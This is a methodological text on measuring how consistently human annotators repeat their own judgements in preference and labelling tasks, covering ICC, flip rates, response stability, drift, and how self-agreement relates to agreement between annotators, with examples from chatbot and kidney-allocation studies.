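When annotators score single responses on a long scale, requiring identical scores in both rounds is too strict a test. The correlation between the two rounds can be used instead, but it doesn't detect a change that shifts every rating by the same amount. In the next table, an annotator rates four responses from 0 to 100. The last two columns show alternative repeat rounds. In the first, she has become stricter and every rating falls by 20 points, while in the second each rating moves 20 points up or down.

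| Response | First round | Repeat round: stricter | Repeat round: up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| 4 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| **Correlation with first round** | | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| **Intraclass correlation** | | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The ordinary correlation is perfect for the stricter round, although every rating has changed. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. Its simplest form, for two ratings per response, is

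$$\text{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + W}$$

$W$ is half the average squared difference between a response's two ratings. $B$ is twice the variance of the responses' average ratings. In the stricter round every difference is 20, so $W$ is 400 / 2 = 200. The average ratings are 20, 40, 60 and 80, which have a variance of 667, so $B$ is 1,333. The ICC is 1,133 / 1,533, or 0.74.

James lists six forms of ICC. For a repeat round, the main choice is between absolute agreement, which counts a uniform shift as inconsistency, and consistency, which ignores it. The consistency form gives the stricter round a perfect 1.00. That is the right result if the team only compares ratings from the same day, because a 20-point shift doesn't change the order of the responses. If the team compares this month's model with last month's, it needs absolute agreement, because the shift would make the new model look 20 points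 worse. The ICC also applies to graded preferences, since quadratic-weighted kappa is an estimate of it, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes.

An ICC of 0.74 does not tell anyone how far apart two ratings have to be before the difference means something. The standard error of measurement does, because it is in the units of the scale:

$$\text{SEM} = \sigma\sqrt{1 - r}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the two rounds and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, roughly their typical distance from the average. If an annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and a test-retest correlation of 0.75, the standard error is 20 × √(1 − 0.75) = 10 points. About two thirds of the time, her rating of a response will be within 10 points of the average she would give it over many attempts.

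Two ratings both contain error, so the difference between them is noisier than either one. Its standard deviation is √2 × 10, or about 14 points, and 95% of differences caused by error alone will be smaller than 1.96 × 14.1, or about 28 points. This threshold, which clinicians use for blood values, is called the "critical difference". It applies whether the two ratings are of the same response or different ones. If this annotator gives one response 70 and another 55, the 15-point difference is only weak evidence that she would usually rate the first one higher.

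A fixed cut-off can count random error as inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* treats scores at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, about 29% of repeats would differ by that much even if the annotator's opinion never changed.

The correlation also depends on which responses the annotator sees. Suppose she next rates only responses from strong models, and her ratings now have a standard deviation of 12. If her error is still 10 points, the correlation falls from 0.75 to 0.31 (1 − 100/144). Reporting the standard error along with the correlation shows that she has not become less precise. However, the standard error assumes errors of similar size across the scale, and ratings near 0 or 100 have less room to vary.

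### From self-agreement to choice probability

For preference pairs, self-agreement is easy to misread as the share of labels that reflect the annotator's usual view. It is normally lower than that. Suppose Nadia has a usual answer on every pair and gives it with probability $p$ each time, independently of what she said before. She gives the same answer twice if she gives her usual answer both times, with probability $p \times p$, or her unusual answer both times, with probability $(1-p) \times (1-p)$. So

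$$\text{self-agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If $p$ is 0.8, self-agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. A flip rate of 32% therefore fits an annotator who gives her usual answer four times out of five. The flip rate is higher than her 20% rate of unusual answers because either round can produce one. The formula for recovering $p$ from self-agreement $s$ is $p = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \sqrt{2s - 1})$.

| Self-agreement | Probability of the usual answer |
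|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 75% | 85% |
| 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% |

The formula has no solution when self-agreement is below 50%. Self-agreement can fall below 50% by chance when there are only a few repeats, but it shouldn't in a large sample unless something systematic is reversing the answers. For example, an annotator who always clicks left will reverse their answer whenever the team swaps the positions of the two responses on the repeat.

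The table assumes that all pairs are equally hard for Nadia, which is unlikely. Suppose another annotator, Tom, is certain on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the other 64%. He repeats all of his certain answers and half of his random ones, so his self-agreement is 36% + 32% = 68%, the same as Nadia's.

A third or fourth judgement from Nadia would help to establish her usual answer on any pair. Extra judgements wouldn't do this for most of Tom's pairs, because he has no usual answer on them. A reward model's accuracy ceiling also depends on the annotator, since the best possible prediction would match 80% of Nadia's labels but only 68% of Tom's.

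A third round does not help. Nadia gives three identical answers on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of pairs. Tom does so on all of his certain pairs and a quarter of the others, and 36% + 16% is also 52%. This is not a coincidence of the numbers. The chance that two answers differ is $2p(1-p)$ and the chance that three are not all alike is $3p(1-p)$. Whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs, the second is always one and a half times the first, so the third round adds no information about the mix. (This assumes that the labels A and B are arbitrary, so that only matches between answers carry information.)

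With four rounds, the two annotators finally look different:

| Four answers to the same pair | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 41% | 44% |
| Three against one | 44% | 32% |
| Two against two | 15% | 24% |

The share of identical answers is a poor way to distinguish Nadia from Tom, because a team would need about 2,300 pairs to reliably detect a difference of 3 points. Even splits are much more informative, and about 150 pairs would usually be enough. At four judgements per pair, that is still 600 judgements from one person, who may well start to remember the pairs. Real annotators are probably somewhere between Nadia and Tom, so their pattern would be even harder to identify. For most projects, it is more practical to collect two rounds and accept that 68% self-agreement is compatible with either pattern.

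### The share of dominant answers

Some studies show each item more than twice and report a different measure. In their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues showed six scenarios twice in every session. Participants who completed three to five sessions therefore saw each scenario between six and ten times. For each scenario, the researchers found the patient that the participant chose most often, the dominant answer, and calculated

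$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the participant gave the dominant answer}}{\text{times the participant saw the scenario}}$$

Someone who chose patient A on eight of ten occasions has a stability of 80%. Stability estimates the probability of the usual answer, so it isn't comparable with self-agreement. If a study reports an average stability of 80%, the flip rate between any two occasions, setting aside chance effects, is 32% if everyone gives their usual answer to each scenario 80% of the time. It falls to 20% only if every scenario is either certain or a 50/50 choice.

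The measure also flatters inconsistent people, because it chooses the dominant answer after seeing the results. A person who tosses a coin twice gets two identical answers half the time, for a stability of 100%, and one of each half the time, for 50%. The average is 75%, although there is no preference at all. More presentations reduce this bias but don't remove it:

| Times shown | Average stability of a coin-tosser | Average stability if the usual answer has probability 80% |
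|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 4 | 69% | 81% |
| 6 | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |

The bias is largest for inconsistent participants, whom the study most needs to identify. With two presentations, someone who answers at random scores only 9 points away from someone with a fairly clear preference, compared with 18 points with ten presentations. Participants who attend fewer sessions will also look slightly more stable than equally inconsistent people who attend them all.

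Counting matching pairs of answers avoids this. If someone chooses A on $a$ of $n$ occasions and B on $b$, the share of matching pairs is

$$\frac{a(a-1) + b(b-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

When an annotator sees an item more than twice, self-agreement can be measured as the share of pairs of their answers that match. For eight As and two Bs this is (56 + 2) / 90, or 64%. With two presentations, the measure is the same as ordinary self-agreement. An annotator who chooses between A and B by tossing a coin averages 50% however many times the item appears. Calculating this share is also the first step in calculating Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several annotators that James describes. A team with data from more than two rounds should use this measure, calculating it for each item and then averaging over items so that those with more presentations don't dominate.

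### Checks that need no repeats

Repeat rounds cost money, so researchers have looked for signs of inconsistency in labels that annotators give only once. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes checking for circular preferences. If an annotator prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, her three answers can't all reflect one ranking. The check needs only one session, which avoids the fatigue and delay of judging the same items again.

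Three comparisons with two possible answers each can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular. An annotator who guesses at random therefore looks consistent in three quarters of triples, which is why Amidei considers the check unsuitable for forced choices. If annotators may declare ties, 13 of the 27 possible results are consistent, so the chance level drops to 48% and the check can detect guessing more easily.

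An annotator like Nadia is hard to spot by counting circles. If three responses have a true order and she follows it with probability 0.8 on each pair, her choices form a circle in 16% of triples, compared with 25% for pure guessing. But the best and worst of three responses are usually easier to tell apart than neighbours. If she gets that comparison right 95% of the time, the rate of circles falls to 7%, although she would still change her answer on 32% of repeats of each of the other two pairs. A low rate of circles is therefore weak evidence that she would repeat her answers.

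An annotator can also give the same answers every week and still have circular preferences. She might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. Amidei acknowledges this problem for broad criteria such as overall quality, which many preference datasets ask about. Checking for circularity also requires one person to compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, so it cannot be done on datasets with one pair per prompt.

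Another approach is to collect both ratings and direct comparisons of the same responses. If an annotator gives A a 6 and B a 4, she should also prefer A when she sees them side by side. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tried this in *Peering Through Preferences*, using responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Annotators rated responses from 1 to 7 and could call two responses equal when comparing them. Across 500 human comparisons, the two methods gave the same result only 40.6% of the time. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, acting as an AI judge on about 42,000 comparisons, the figure was 42%.

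These figures became known as a 60% rate of disagreement, which makes the contradiction sound worse than it was. In about 45% of the human comparisons, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. In another 14.2%, the ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same response about two thirds of the time.

That is still a lot of reversals, but they don't measure how often a person changes her mind. Bansal and colleagues collected the two kinds of feedback independently, and their discussion of individual cases suggests that different people may have given the ratings and the comparisons. If so, part of the mismatch is disagreement between annotators. The task also changed. In one case, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while raters marked it down for its density. A perfectly consistent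 person could do both, because seeing two texts side by side draws attention to different qualities.

This makes the comparison useful for choosing a feedback format. In the same study, the format even affected which reward model looked better. The model trained on comparisons did clearly better when people compared the resulting responses, but slightly worse when they rated them. However, a changed answer can be counted as a flip only in a repeat round, because only then do the person, the item and the question all stay the same.

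## How often annotators change their answers, and why

Few studies have people judge the same chatbot responses twice, and those that do are small. The largest studies that repeat choices between two options are instead about which of two patients should receive a donor kidney. Researchers showed the same person the same pair up to 20 times, so they can say much more about who changes their mind and on what.

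### Chatbot responses

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to stored facts about the participant and one without. For example, someone who asked when to work on a presentation could choose between general advice and a plan built around noon, when they were usually most productive. The ten people who returned after three days changed their choice on 24 of 75 pairs, a flip rate of 32%.

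The rate of changed answers may be slightly higher for the whole dataset. Strong preferences made up 61% of the repeats, but only 43% of all preferences in the dataset if the 291 "much better" pairs the researchers kept for their reward model were all of the strong ones. Reweighting the repeats to match that 43% share lowers self-agreement from 68% to about 65%. Neither figure covers ties, which were 18% of the original judgements, because participants had expressed a preference the first time they judged each of the 75 repeated pairs.

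This correction only makes sense if people are more consistent when they feel strongly. The gap between strong and slight preferences (34 of 46 repeated, against 17 of 29) could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a 21% probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone. If the true rates are 74% and 59%, a study would need about 150 repeats of each kind to detect the difference reliably, and more if the repeats all came from ten people.

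The researchers relied on the gap anyway and tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs. It predicted 72.8% of these choices, which they describe as approaching the participants' consistency of 73.9%. But with only 46 repeats, the participants' true consistency could be from about 60% to 84%, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model could still improve.

A day after collecting the ratings of overall similarity described above, Qiu and colleagues had the same annotators rate the pairs separately for meaning and form, again with hidden repeats. Annotators gave exactly the same rating on 18 of 24 repeats for form and 19 for meaning, compared with 16 for overall similarity.

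These flips happened within a single session, which left little time for anyone's standard to change, so most of them are probably random variation. Reversing the order of the responses is also unlikely to have caused them, because the similarity of two responses doesn't depend on their order. Each flip was only one point, whereas a flip on a preference pair reverses which response wins.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

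Boerstler and colleagues ran two experiments in which people saw 60 pairs of hypothetical patients per session and chose one patient from each pair. They completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first experiment described each patient by four features, such as past crimes and number of children, and the second by five. After exclusions, 19 people remained in the first experiment and 52 in the second. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second experiment.

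The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life but could work only 10 hours a week. The second would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week and had waited two years longer for a kidney. Participants chose the first patient about 63% of the time.

In the second experiment, people gave their dominant answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones. As explained above, the remaining share is lower than the flip rate, which is about $2s(1-s)$ for someone who gives their dominant answer with frequency $s$. Averaging this over a group requires knowing how much its members differ, which Boerstler and colleagues report. If $m$ is the average stability and $d$ is its standard deviation across people, then

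$$\text{flip rate} \approx 2\,[\,m(1-m) - d^2\,]$$

For the least stable pair, $m$ is 0.858 and $d$ is 0.141, which gives a flip rate of 20%. Each person saw the pair only about 10 to 20 times, and correcting for that raises the estimate to between 21% and 23%. The other two hard pairs have flip rates of about 21% and 18%, and the easy pairs have rates of 1% or 2%.

Individual participants varied widely around these averages. On the hardest pair of the first experiment, 12 of the 19 participants gave the same answer every time, while four gave their dominant answer only 60% to 70% of the time. But in the second experiment, only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

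Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight features and 404 people who completed three to five sessions. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five took a little over eight days. In two of the six repeated pairs, one patient was better on seven of the eight features. In the other four pairs, each patient was better on the same number of features.

The average share of non-dominant answers ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. Keswani and colleagues describe this share as how often people change their response, but by the conversion above, a 6% share corresponds to a flip rate of 6% to 11%, and a 20% share to a flip rate of 20% to 32%. If people differed from one another as much as they did in the earlier study, the flip rate for the least stable pair would be about 30%. That is close to the 32% for chatbot responses, although the tasks have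 little in common.

| Judgement | Time between judgements | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two chatbot responses | 3 days | 32% |
| Similarity of two responses (five-point scale) | same session | 21–33% |
| Kidney, 52 people, easy pairs | up to 2 weeks | 1–2% |
| Kidney, 52 people, hard pairs | up to 2 weeks | 18–23% |
| Kidney, 404 people, most stable pair | up to about 8 days | 6–11% |
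| Kidney, 404 people, least stable pair | up to about 8 days | 20–32% |

The gap in flip rate between easy and hard pairs in the 52-person experiment is larger than most of the gaps between studies, so a dataset's overall flip rate depends heavily on its mix of pairs. With flip rates of 1.5% on easy pairs and 20% on hard ones, a dataset that is 70% easy would have an overall rate of about 7%, and one that is 70% hard would have a rate of about 14%. If one project reports 93% self-agreement and another 86%, the difference may come entirely from the mix of pairs rather than the quality of the annotators.

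### Close calls and careless answers

Boerstler and colleagues found little sign that people change their answers because they rush. On all three hard pairs in the second experiment, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice than over answers that matched it, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Excluding every answer given in under nine seconds did not raise average stability, which was 93.1% with the quick answers and 92.1% without them.

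Misclicks don't explain much either. In the second experiment, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. But the researchers recruited only people with an approval rating of at least 98% on earlier jobs, and they discarded sessions with failed attention checks. Carelessness may matter more among unscreened annotators.

Having many differences to keep in mind is also not enough to make people change their answers. One of the easy pairs differed on all five features, like the three hard ones, but four of the five differences favoured the same patient, and people gave their dominant answer 99% of the time.

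How close the two options are for the person choosing matters more. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used those weights to score both patients in a pair. On the hard pairs, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more consistent answers, with a correlation of 0.54.

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators change their answers more often when two options have similar scores. If one option's score is higher by 4, a person picks it 98% of the time, and their answers on two separate occasions differ about 4% of the time. This flip rate rises to 21% if the score is higher by 2, and to almost 50% if it is higher by only 0.2. An annotator may therefore flip on close pairs even if their priorities haven't changed.

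The correlation Boerstler and colleagues found could be partly circular, since they estimated the weights from all of a participant's choices, including those on the repeated pairs. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights without the repeated pairs. But in their measure of closeness, someone who answers mostly at random gets weights near zero, so every pair looks like a close call. Boerstler and colleagues prevented this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Each study avoids the other's problem and both find the same relationship, so it is probably real.

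Keswani and colleagues also found lower stability among people who seemed to weigh many features instead of one or two. This result is harder to interpret. Weighing many features may well make a decision harder to repeat, but random answers also produce estimated weights spread over many features. Inconsistent people would therefore look as if they had complicated priorities even if they had none.

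The pairs that annotators answer inconsistently are also the useful ones for training a model. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult choices reveal the most about a person's priorities. Everyone prefers a patient who gains more years and is better in most other ways, so a model learns little from that choice. The same applies to chatbot responses. A team that deliberately collects labels on close pairs should expect a high flip rate, and shouldn't conclude from it that the annotators are bad.

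### When the later answer is better

Annotators can also change an answer because they have become better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to find techniques of social influence in AI-written dialogues about the manipulation of teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and teenagers. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

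Annotators could mark several of 20 techniques in a text, so the researchers compared sets of labels. If someone marked flattery and liking the first time, then flattery and labelling the second, the sets overlap by one third because they share one of three techniques. Krippendorff's alpha based on this overlap averaged 0.44 between an annotator's two rounds, which is fairly low. On average, annotators repeated 65% of their labels for a technique in the second round.

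Many of the changes went in the same direction. Annotators dropped the broad label "liking" more often than they kept it, and most often replaced it with "labelling". "Liking" became 25% less common and "labelling" 46% more common, while the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as annotators learning to replace vague impressions with more specific categories. Interviews partly support this interpretation, since annotators reported that the boundaries between techniques became clearer with practice.

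The researchers also tested whether the later labels were more useful to a model. They gave 30 labelled examples to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and asked it to label the dialogues from the middle of the project. Its labels overlapped with the annotators' by 0.536 on average when the examples came from the second round, and by 0.521 when they came from the first. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, the later labels produced a gain of less than 0.01.

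These gains are small, and they don't prove that the later labels are more accurate. The same annotators labelled the test dialogues, after the first round and before the second. They had also attended a session between the first round and the main phase that cleared up misunderstandings about the task. So the second-round labels may have more in common with the test labels without being more accurate. Settling this would require texts with known correct answers, which Markiewicz and colleagues didn't have.

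The evidence of learning is somewhat better for the experts, whose agreement with one another rose from 0.383 to 0.405 while agreement among the other annotators stayed at about 0.29. The experts were also more consistent with themselves (0.51 against 0.39). Annotators who keep most of their answers may therefore still be learning, because the few answers they change can be improvements.

Perfect self-agreement isn't always desirable, because annotators may change their answers as they learn. A repeat round that covers an annotator's first weeks on a project will count some of this learning as inconsistency. To estimate random variation alone, a team should start the repeats after a practice period. It could also keep some repeats from the practice period to find out whether the earliest labels still reflect how the annotators work.

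### Telling drift from random variation

Learning is one kind of drift, a systematic change in an annotator's standard. Drift can also make labels worse, for instance if a tired annotator starts to favor the shorter response. Drift changes an annotator's probability of choosing a given response over time, while under random variation that probability stays the same and only her answers differ. The overall flip rate can't distinguish drift from random variation, but a team can look for drift in several ways.

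**Repeats within and between sessions.** If an annotator's choice probability stays the same, repeat answers should differ as often within a session as between sessions, but if it changes between sessions, they will differ more often between sessions. The difference between these two rates is the square of the change in choice probability, the same formula as for position bias. A shift from 0.9 to 0.3 adds 36 percentage points to the flip rate and is hard to overlook, but a shift of 20 percentage points adds only 4, which a small study would miss.

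A gap can also arise because annotators remember their answers from earlier in the same session, which lowers the within-session rate, or because they are stricter on some days than others, without any lasting trend. Comparing nearby sessions with distant ones helps with the second problem, because these daily shifts should affect both about equally. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment and in Keswani and colleagues' study saw the repeated pairs twice in a session, so the data allow this comparison, but the stability figures above pool all the presentations.

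Random flips should go in each direction about equally often. Suppose an annotator labels 100 responses as safe or harmful, then labels them again and changes 16 answers, 13 from safe to harmful and three from harmful to safe. Random flips would be at least this lopsided only about 2% of the time, so she has probably become stricter. Comparing the two directions needs no extra data and can detect a shift that hardly affects the overall flip rate.

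In preference pairs, A and B are arbitrary labels, so the team first has to choose a property of the responses that defines the direction of a flip. It could count how many flips went towards the longer response, or towards the more cautious one. Testing many properties will turn up a lopsided one by chance, so it is best to pick two or three in advance. The same caution applies to Markiewicz and colleagues' 20 techniques, although a 25% fall in one label and a 46% rise in its most common replacement are hard to attribute to chance.

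Changed answers can also follow a pattern without shifting in a consistent direction. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". The expert annotated each myth three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries were fairly consistent (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73), but the labels were much less so (0.17 to 0.29).

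In two of the myths, the expert's readings went through much the same functions in a similar order, but often started them one segment boundary earlier or later. In *Inanna's Descent*, this happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. As a result, the labels look almost unrelated when the readings are compared line by line. The study has only one human reader, who also devised the labels, and Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it. Still, the pattern is a good reason to score each part of a judgement separately. For example, a team whose annotators mark a passage and then classify it may find that only the classification is unstable.

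**Agreement that falls with time.** Unlike random variation, drift makes the flip rate keep rising even after annotators have forgotten their answers, as the word-alignment scores described earlier suggest. Markiewicz and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of hate speech labelling by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, in which self-agreement fell over time.

Keswani and colleagues tested for drift by comparing simple models of each person's choices instead of repeated answers. They fitted a model to the 60 choices a person made in each session, then measured how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient, corrected for chance. Agreement tended to be lower when the gap between sessions was longer, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Drift over roughly a week therefore seems to be real but small for most people. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer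 periods.

Researchers can fit a separate model to each person's answers from each session, then compare the models. This uses all the answers, including those on pairs that appeared only once, but it is hard to decide how much agreement to expect from someone who hasn't changed. Boerstler and colleagues found that models of the same person from two sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

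However, this comparison makes individuals look less consistent than they are, because each model of a single session used at most 60 choices, while the models for comparing different people used all of their sessions and were therefore more precise. Boerstler and colleagues provide a better benchmark, an imaginary participant who applies one fixed rule without error. Models of this participant's sessions agreed with each other 88% of the time, so about 12 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement between real sessions could come from fitting models to so few choices.

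Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of 7 to 9 points as evidence that people change how they decide. But random variation could also cause the gap, since the imaginary participant never slips. A stricter benchmark would be an imaginary participant who keeps the same priorities but flips as often as the real one, so that only disagreement beyond that benchmark would suggest drift.

Keswani and colleagues' measure of how far a person's priorities shift has a similar problem. It adds up the changes from each session to the next, and no change counts as negative, so the total can never fall. Someone whose estimated priorities fluctuate around a fixed point would therefore seem to move steadily away from it. Comparing the first session with the last would show whether the person's priorities had changed overall.

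Their prediction test is more convincing. They split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their repeated answers and the stability of their session models. For the 153 people who were less stable on both, a model trained on one session predicted their choices less and less accurately as time went on. The trend was clear for three of the four sessions used for training. Random variation at a constant level would make prediction equally hard on every later day.

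Fatigue could also make prediction error grow over later sessions if it made the annotator's answers more erratic. A team can check this by training on the last session and predicting the earlier ones. If the annotator's standard has drifted, the error should still grow with distance from the training session. If her later answers are just noisier, the earlier ones should be easier to predict.

In the same study, models trained on a person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people with either kind of instability than for the 147 who were more stable on both measures. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, though that model did worse for all groups. Some of this is true by definition, because nobody can reliably predict the answers of someone who often changes them.

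### Which answer should a system follow?

If an annotator's two answers differ only because of random variation, both are evidence of the same choice probability, and a system should give them equal weight. Deciding how to use the answers is harder when her view has changed. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should then follow the latest preference, an earlier one or some combination, and argue that it depends on why the preference changed.

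Over the sessions, the most stable participants relied increasingly on the features that mattered most to them, but we can't tell why from their choices alone. They may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest of the description, in which case their earlier answers are better because they took everything into account. Or the later answers may be better, because making dozens of choices had taught participants what they cared about.

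Participants whose answers were less stable kept weighing many features. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some may not have formed a view yet, in which case a developer should keep asking until their answers settle. Others may believe that every case is complicated and should be judged afresh. The researchers would follow these participants' current answers but point out the inconsistencies.

A person may also be indifferent. If two patients seem equally deserving, choosing one on Monday and the other on Thursday isn't a contradiction. Boerstler and colleagues accept this but add that the patients are not indifferent, and that who gets a scarce kidney shouldn't depend on somebody's mood. They want systems to recognise when a person has no real preference. Less is usually at stake with chatbot responses, and letting annotators declare a tie solves part of the problem.

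Markiewicz and colleagues' results suggest giving priority to later answers, at least when experts are still learning a difficult task. Shvets would keep every reading, arguing that a text can support more than one and that merging them erases how a particular person interprets it. Keeping every reading makes sense for Sumerian myths, which have no answer key, but less sense for judgements of factual accuracy, where at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong.

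Existing training methods already rely on one explanation or another for changed answers. Keswani and colleagues cite some that give more weight to recent choices and others that are designed to tolerate random errors in the labels. Favouring recent answers wastes much of the data if an annotator's changes are random. But if she has really changed her mind, a method that treats the minority of her answers as errors may discard her new view, because she has had less time to express it.

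Choices alone rarely show which situation applies, so Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to describe their strategy, but only once, at the end, so the descriptions can't show how the strategy had changed. A team could instead ask for a short explanation after an annotator submits a repeat answer that differs from her first. People sometimes invent reasons for choices they made almost at random, so a team should treat these explanations with some caution. But "I hadn't noticed that the second response invents a source" is a good reason to keep the later label, while "they're about equally good" suggests that the pair should count as a tie.

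## Self-agreement compared with agreement between annotators

Most projects never ask an annotator the same question twice and report only how often different annotators agree. That figure partly reflects self-agreement, because people who can't repeat their own answers can't reliably match anyone else's. In the five-pair example near the beginning, Ruth and Karim's self-agreement averaged 90%, while their agreement with each other averaged 50% over the two rounds. The 40-point gap matches the two pairs out of five on which they gave opposite answers both times.

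### Splitting disagreement into two parts

Suppose two annotators judge the same preference pair, with choice probabilities (the chance of picking A if asked afresh) of 0.9 and 0.6. They disagree 42% of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Their flip rates are 18% and 48%, or 33% on average. The remaining 9 percentage points of disagreement are the square of the difference between their choice probabilities (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

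This works for any two choice probabilities $p$ and $q$:

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[\,p(1-p) + q(1-q)\,\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The left side is the chance that the two annotators disagree, and the square bracket is their average flip rate. Multiplying everything out gives $p + q - 2pq$ on both sides. Averaging over many items and many pairs of annotators gives

$$\text{disagreement between annotators} = \text{average flip rate} + \text{mean squared difference in choice probability}$$

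A square is never negative, so self-agreement is on average at least as high as between-annotator agreement. The gap measures lasting differences of view. With three or more labels, the gap is half the sum of the squared differences for all the labels. The formula assumes that each annotator's choice probabilities stay the same and that, given these, the annotator's answers on separate occasions are independent.

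The rule holds for averages but not for every annotator. Someone with a choice probability of 0.6 repeats her answer 52% of the time. If her colleagues all have a choice probability of 0.95, she agrees with them 59% of the time, more often than with herself. A team that finds such an annotator has little reason to treat her unusual answers as a distinct point of view.

Agreement between annotators gives a lower limit on their average self-agreement without repeat labeling. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people agreed on 73% to 77% of text summaries, 63% of chatbot responses judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% of pieces of music. Apart from sampling error, the annotators who judged the chatbot responses must have had an average self-agreement of at least 63% on them. Their self-agreement could have been as high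 as 100% if all the disagreement came from lasting differences between annotators.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove the same result for a whole population of annotators. They also show that no amount of data with one forced choice per annotator can separate the two parts. Suppose half of all annotators pick A on some pair. At least three situations would produce that result:

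| What lies behind the even split | Disagreement between annotators | Flip rate | Ties, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it changes from day to day | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds the responses equally good | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating items shows whether annotators have a lasting disagreement, and offering a tie option shows which annotators are indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues match each situation to a different response: average out the noise, train a personalised model, or ask for more information. They add that a lasting disagreement isn't necessarily worth preserving.

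Classifying individual pairs in this way takes an unrealistic amount of data. In their simulation, Saravanan and colleagues gave every question 512 single labels plus up to 64 repeats, while the large preference datasets described earlier often have three to five labels per pair. Estimating the average gap over a dataset takes only a few hundred repeats.

The two measures must cover the same items, since people agree less on close pairs both with themselves and with each other. To measure the gap, the protocol for 50 annotators needs a second annotator to judge each of the ten pairs that the first one repeats. This requires up to 500 extra labels unless the project already collects several judgements per pair. The protocol measures self-agreement to within about 5 points, so it would probably detect a gap of 10 points but could easily miss one of 3.

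### An experiment with disputed items

*Consistency is Key* is one of the few studies that report both measures on the same items. In the experiment described earlier, 16 American crowdworkers judged 200 disputed items twice, two weeks apart. They labelled some texts as offensive or not, and others as positive, negative or objective. In the textual entailment task, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression refers to something, as "it" does in "I dropped it" but not in "it is raining".

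| Task | Agreement between annotators | Self-agreement | Gap (points) | Flip rate as a share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 | 81% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 | 85% |
| Textual entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 | 66% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 | 77% |

Two annotators disagreed on 33.3% of items, while one annotator disagreed with herself on 25.8%. About three quarters of the disagreement could therefore come from people's own inconsistency. On the offensive language task, the gap between the two kinds of disagreement was 6.1 points. A gap of that size would result if two annotators' chances of calling the same text offensive typically differed by about 25 percentage points.

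These shares apply only to disputed items, which include close calls that people answer inconsistently and texts that people disagree about for lasting reasons. The mix could be quite different in a random sample.

The gap between self-agreement and agreement between annotators is largest on textual entailment, which people often think of as objective. The researchers had expected the two social tasks, offensive language and sentiment, to be more subjective than the two linguistic ones. Perhaps annotators have different but steady standards for when a sentence "follows", for example in how much background knowledge they allow. The ranking is tentative, because the paper's statistical tests found no significant difference between entailment and either social task on either measure.

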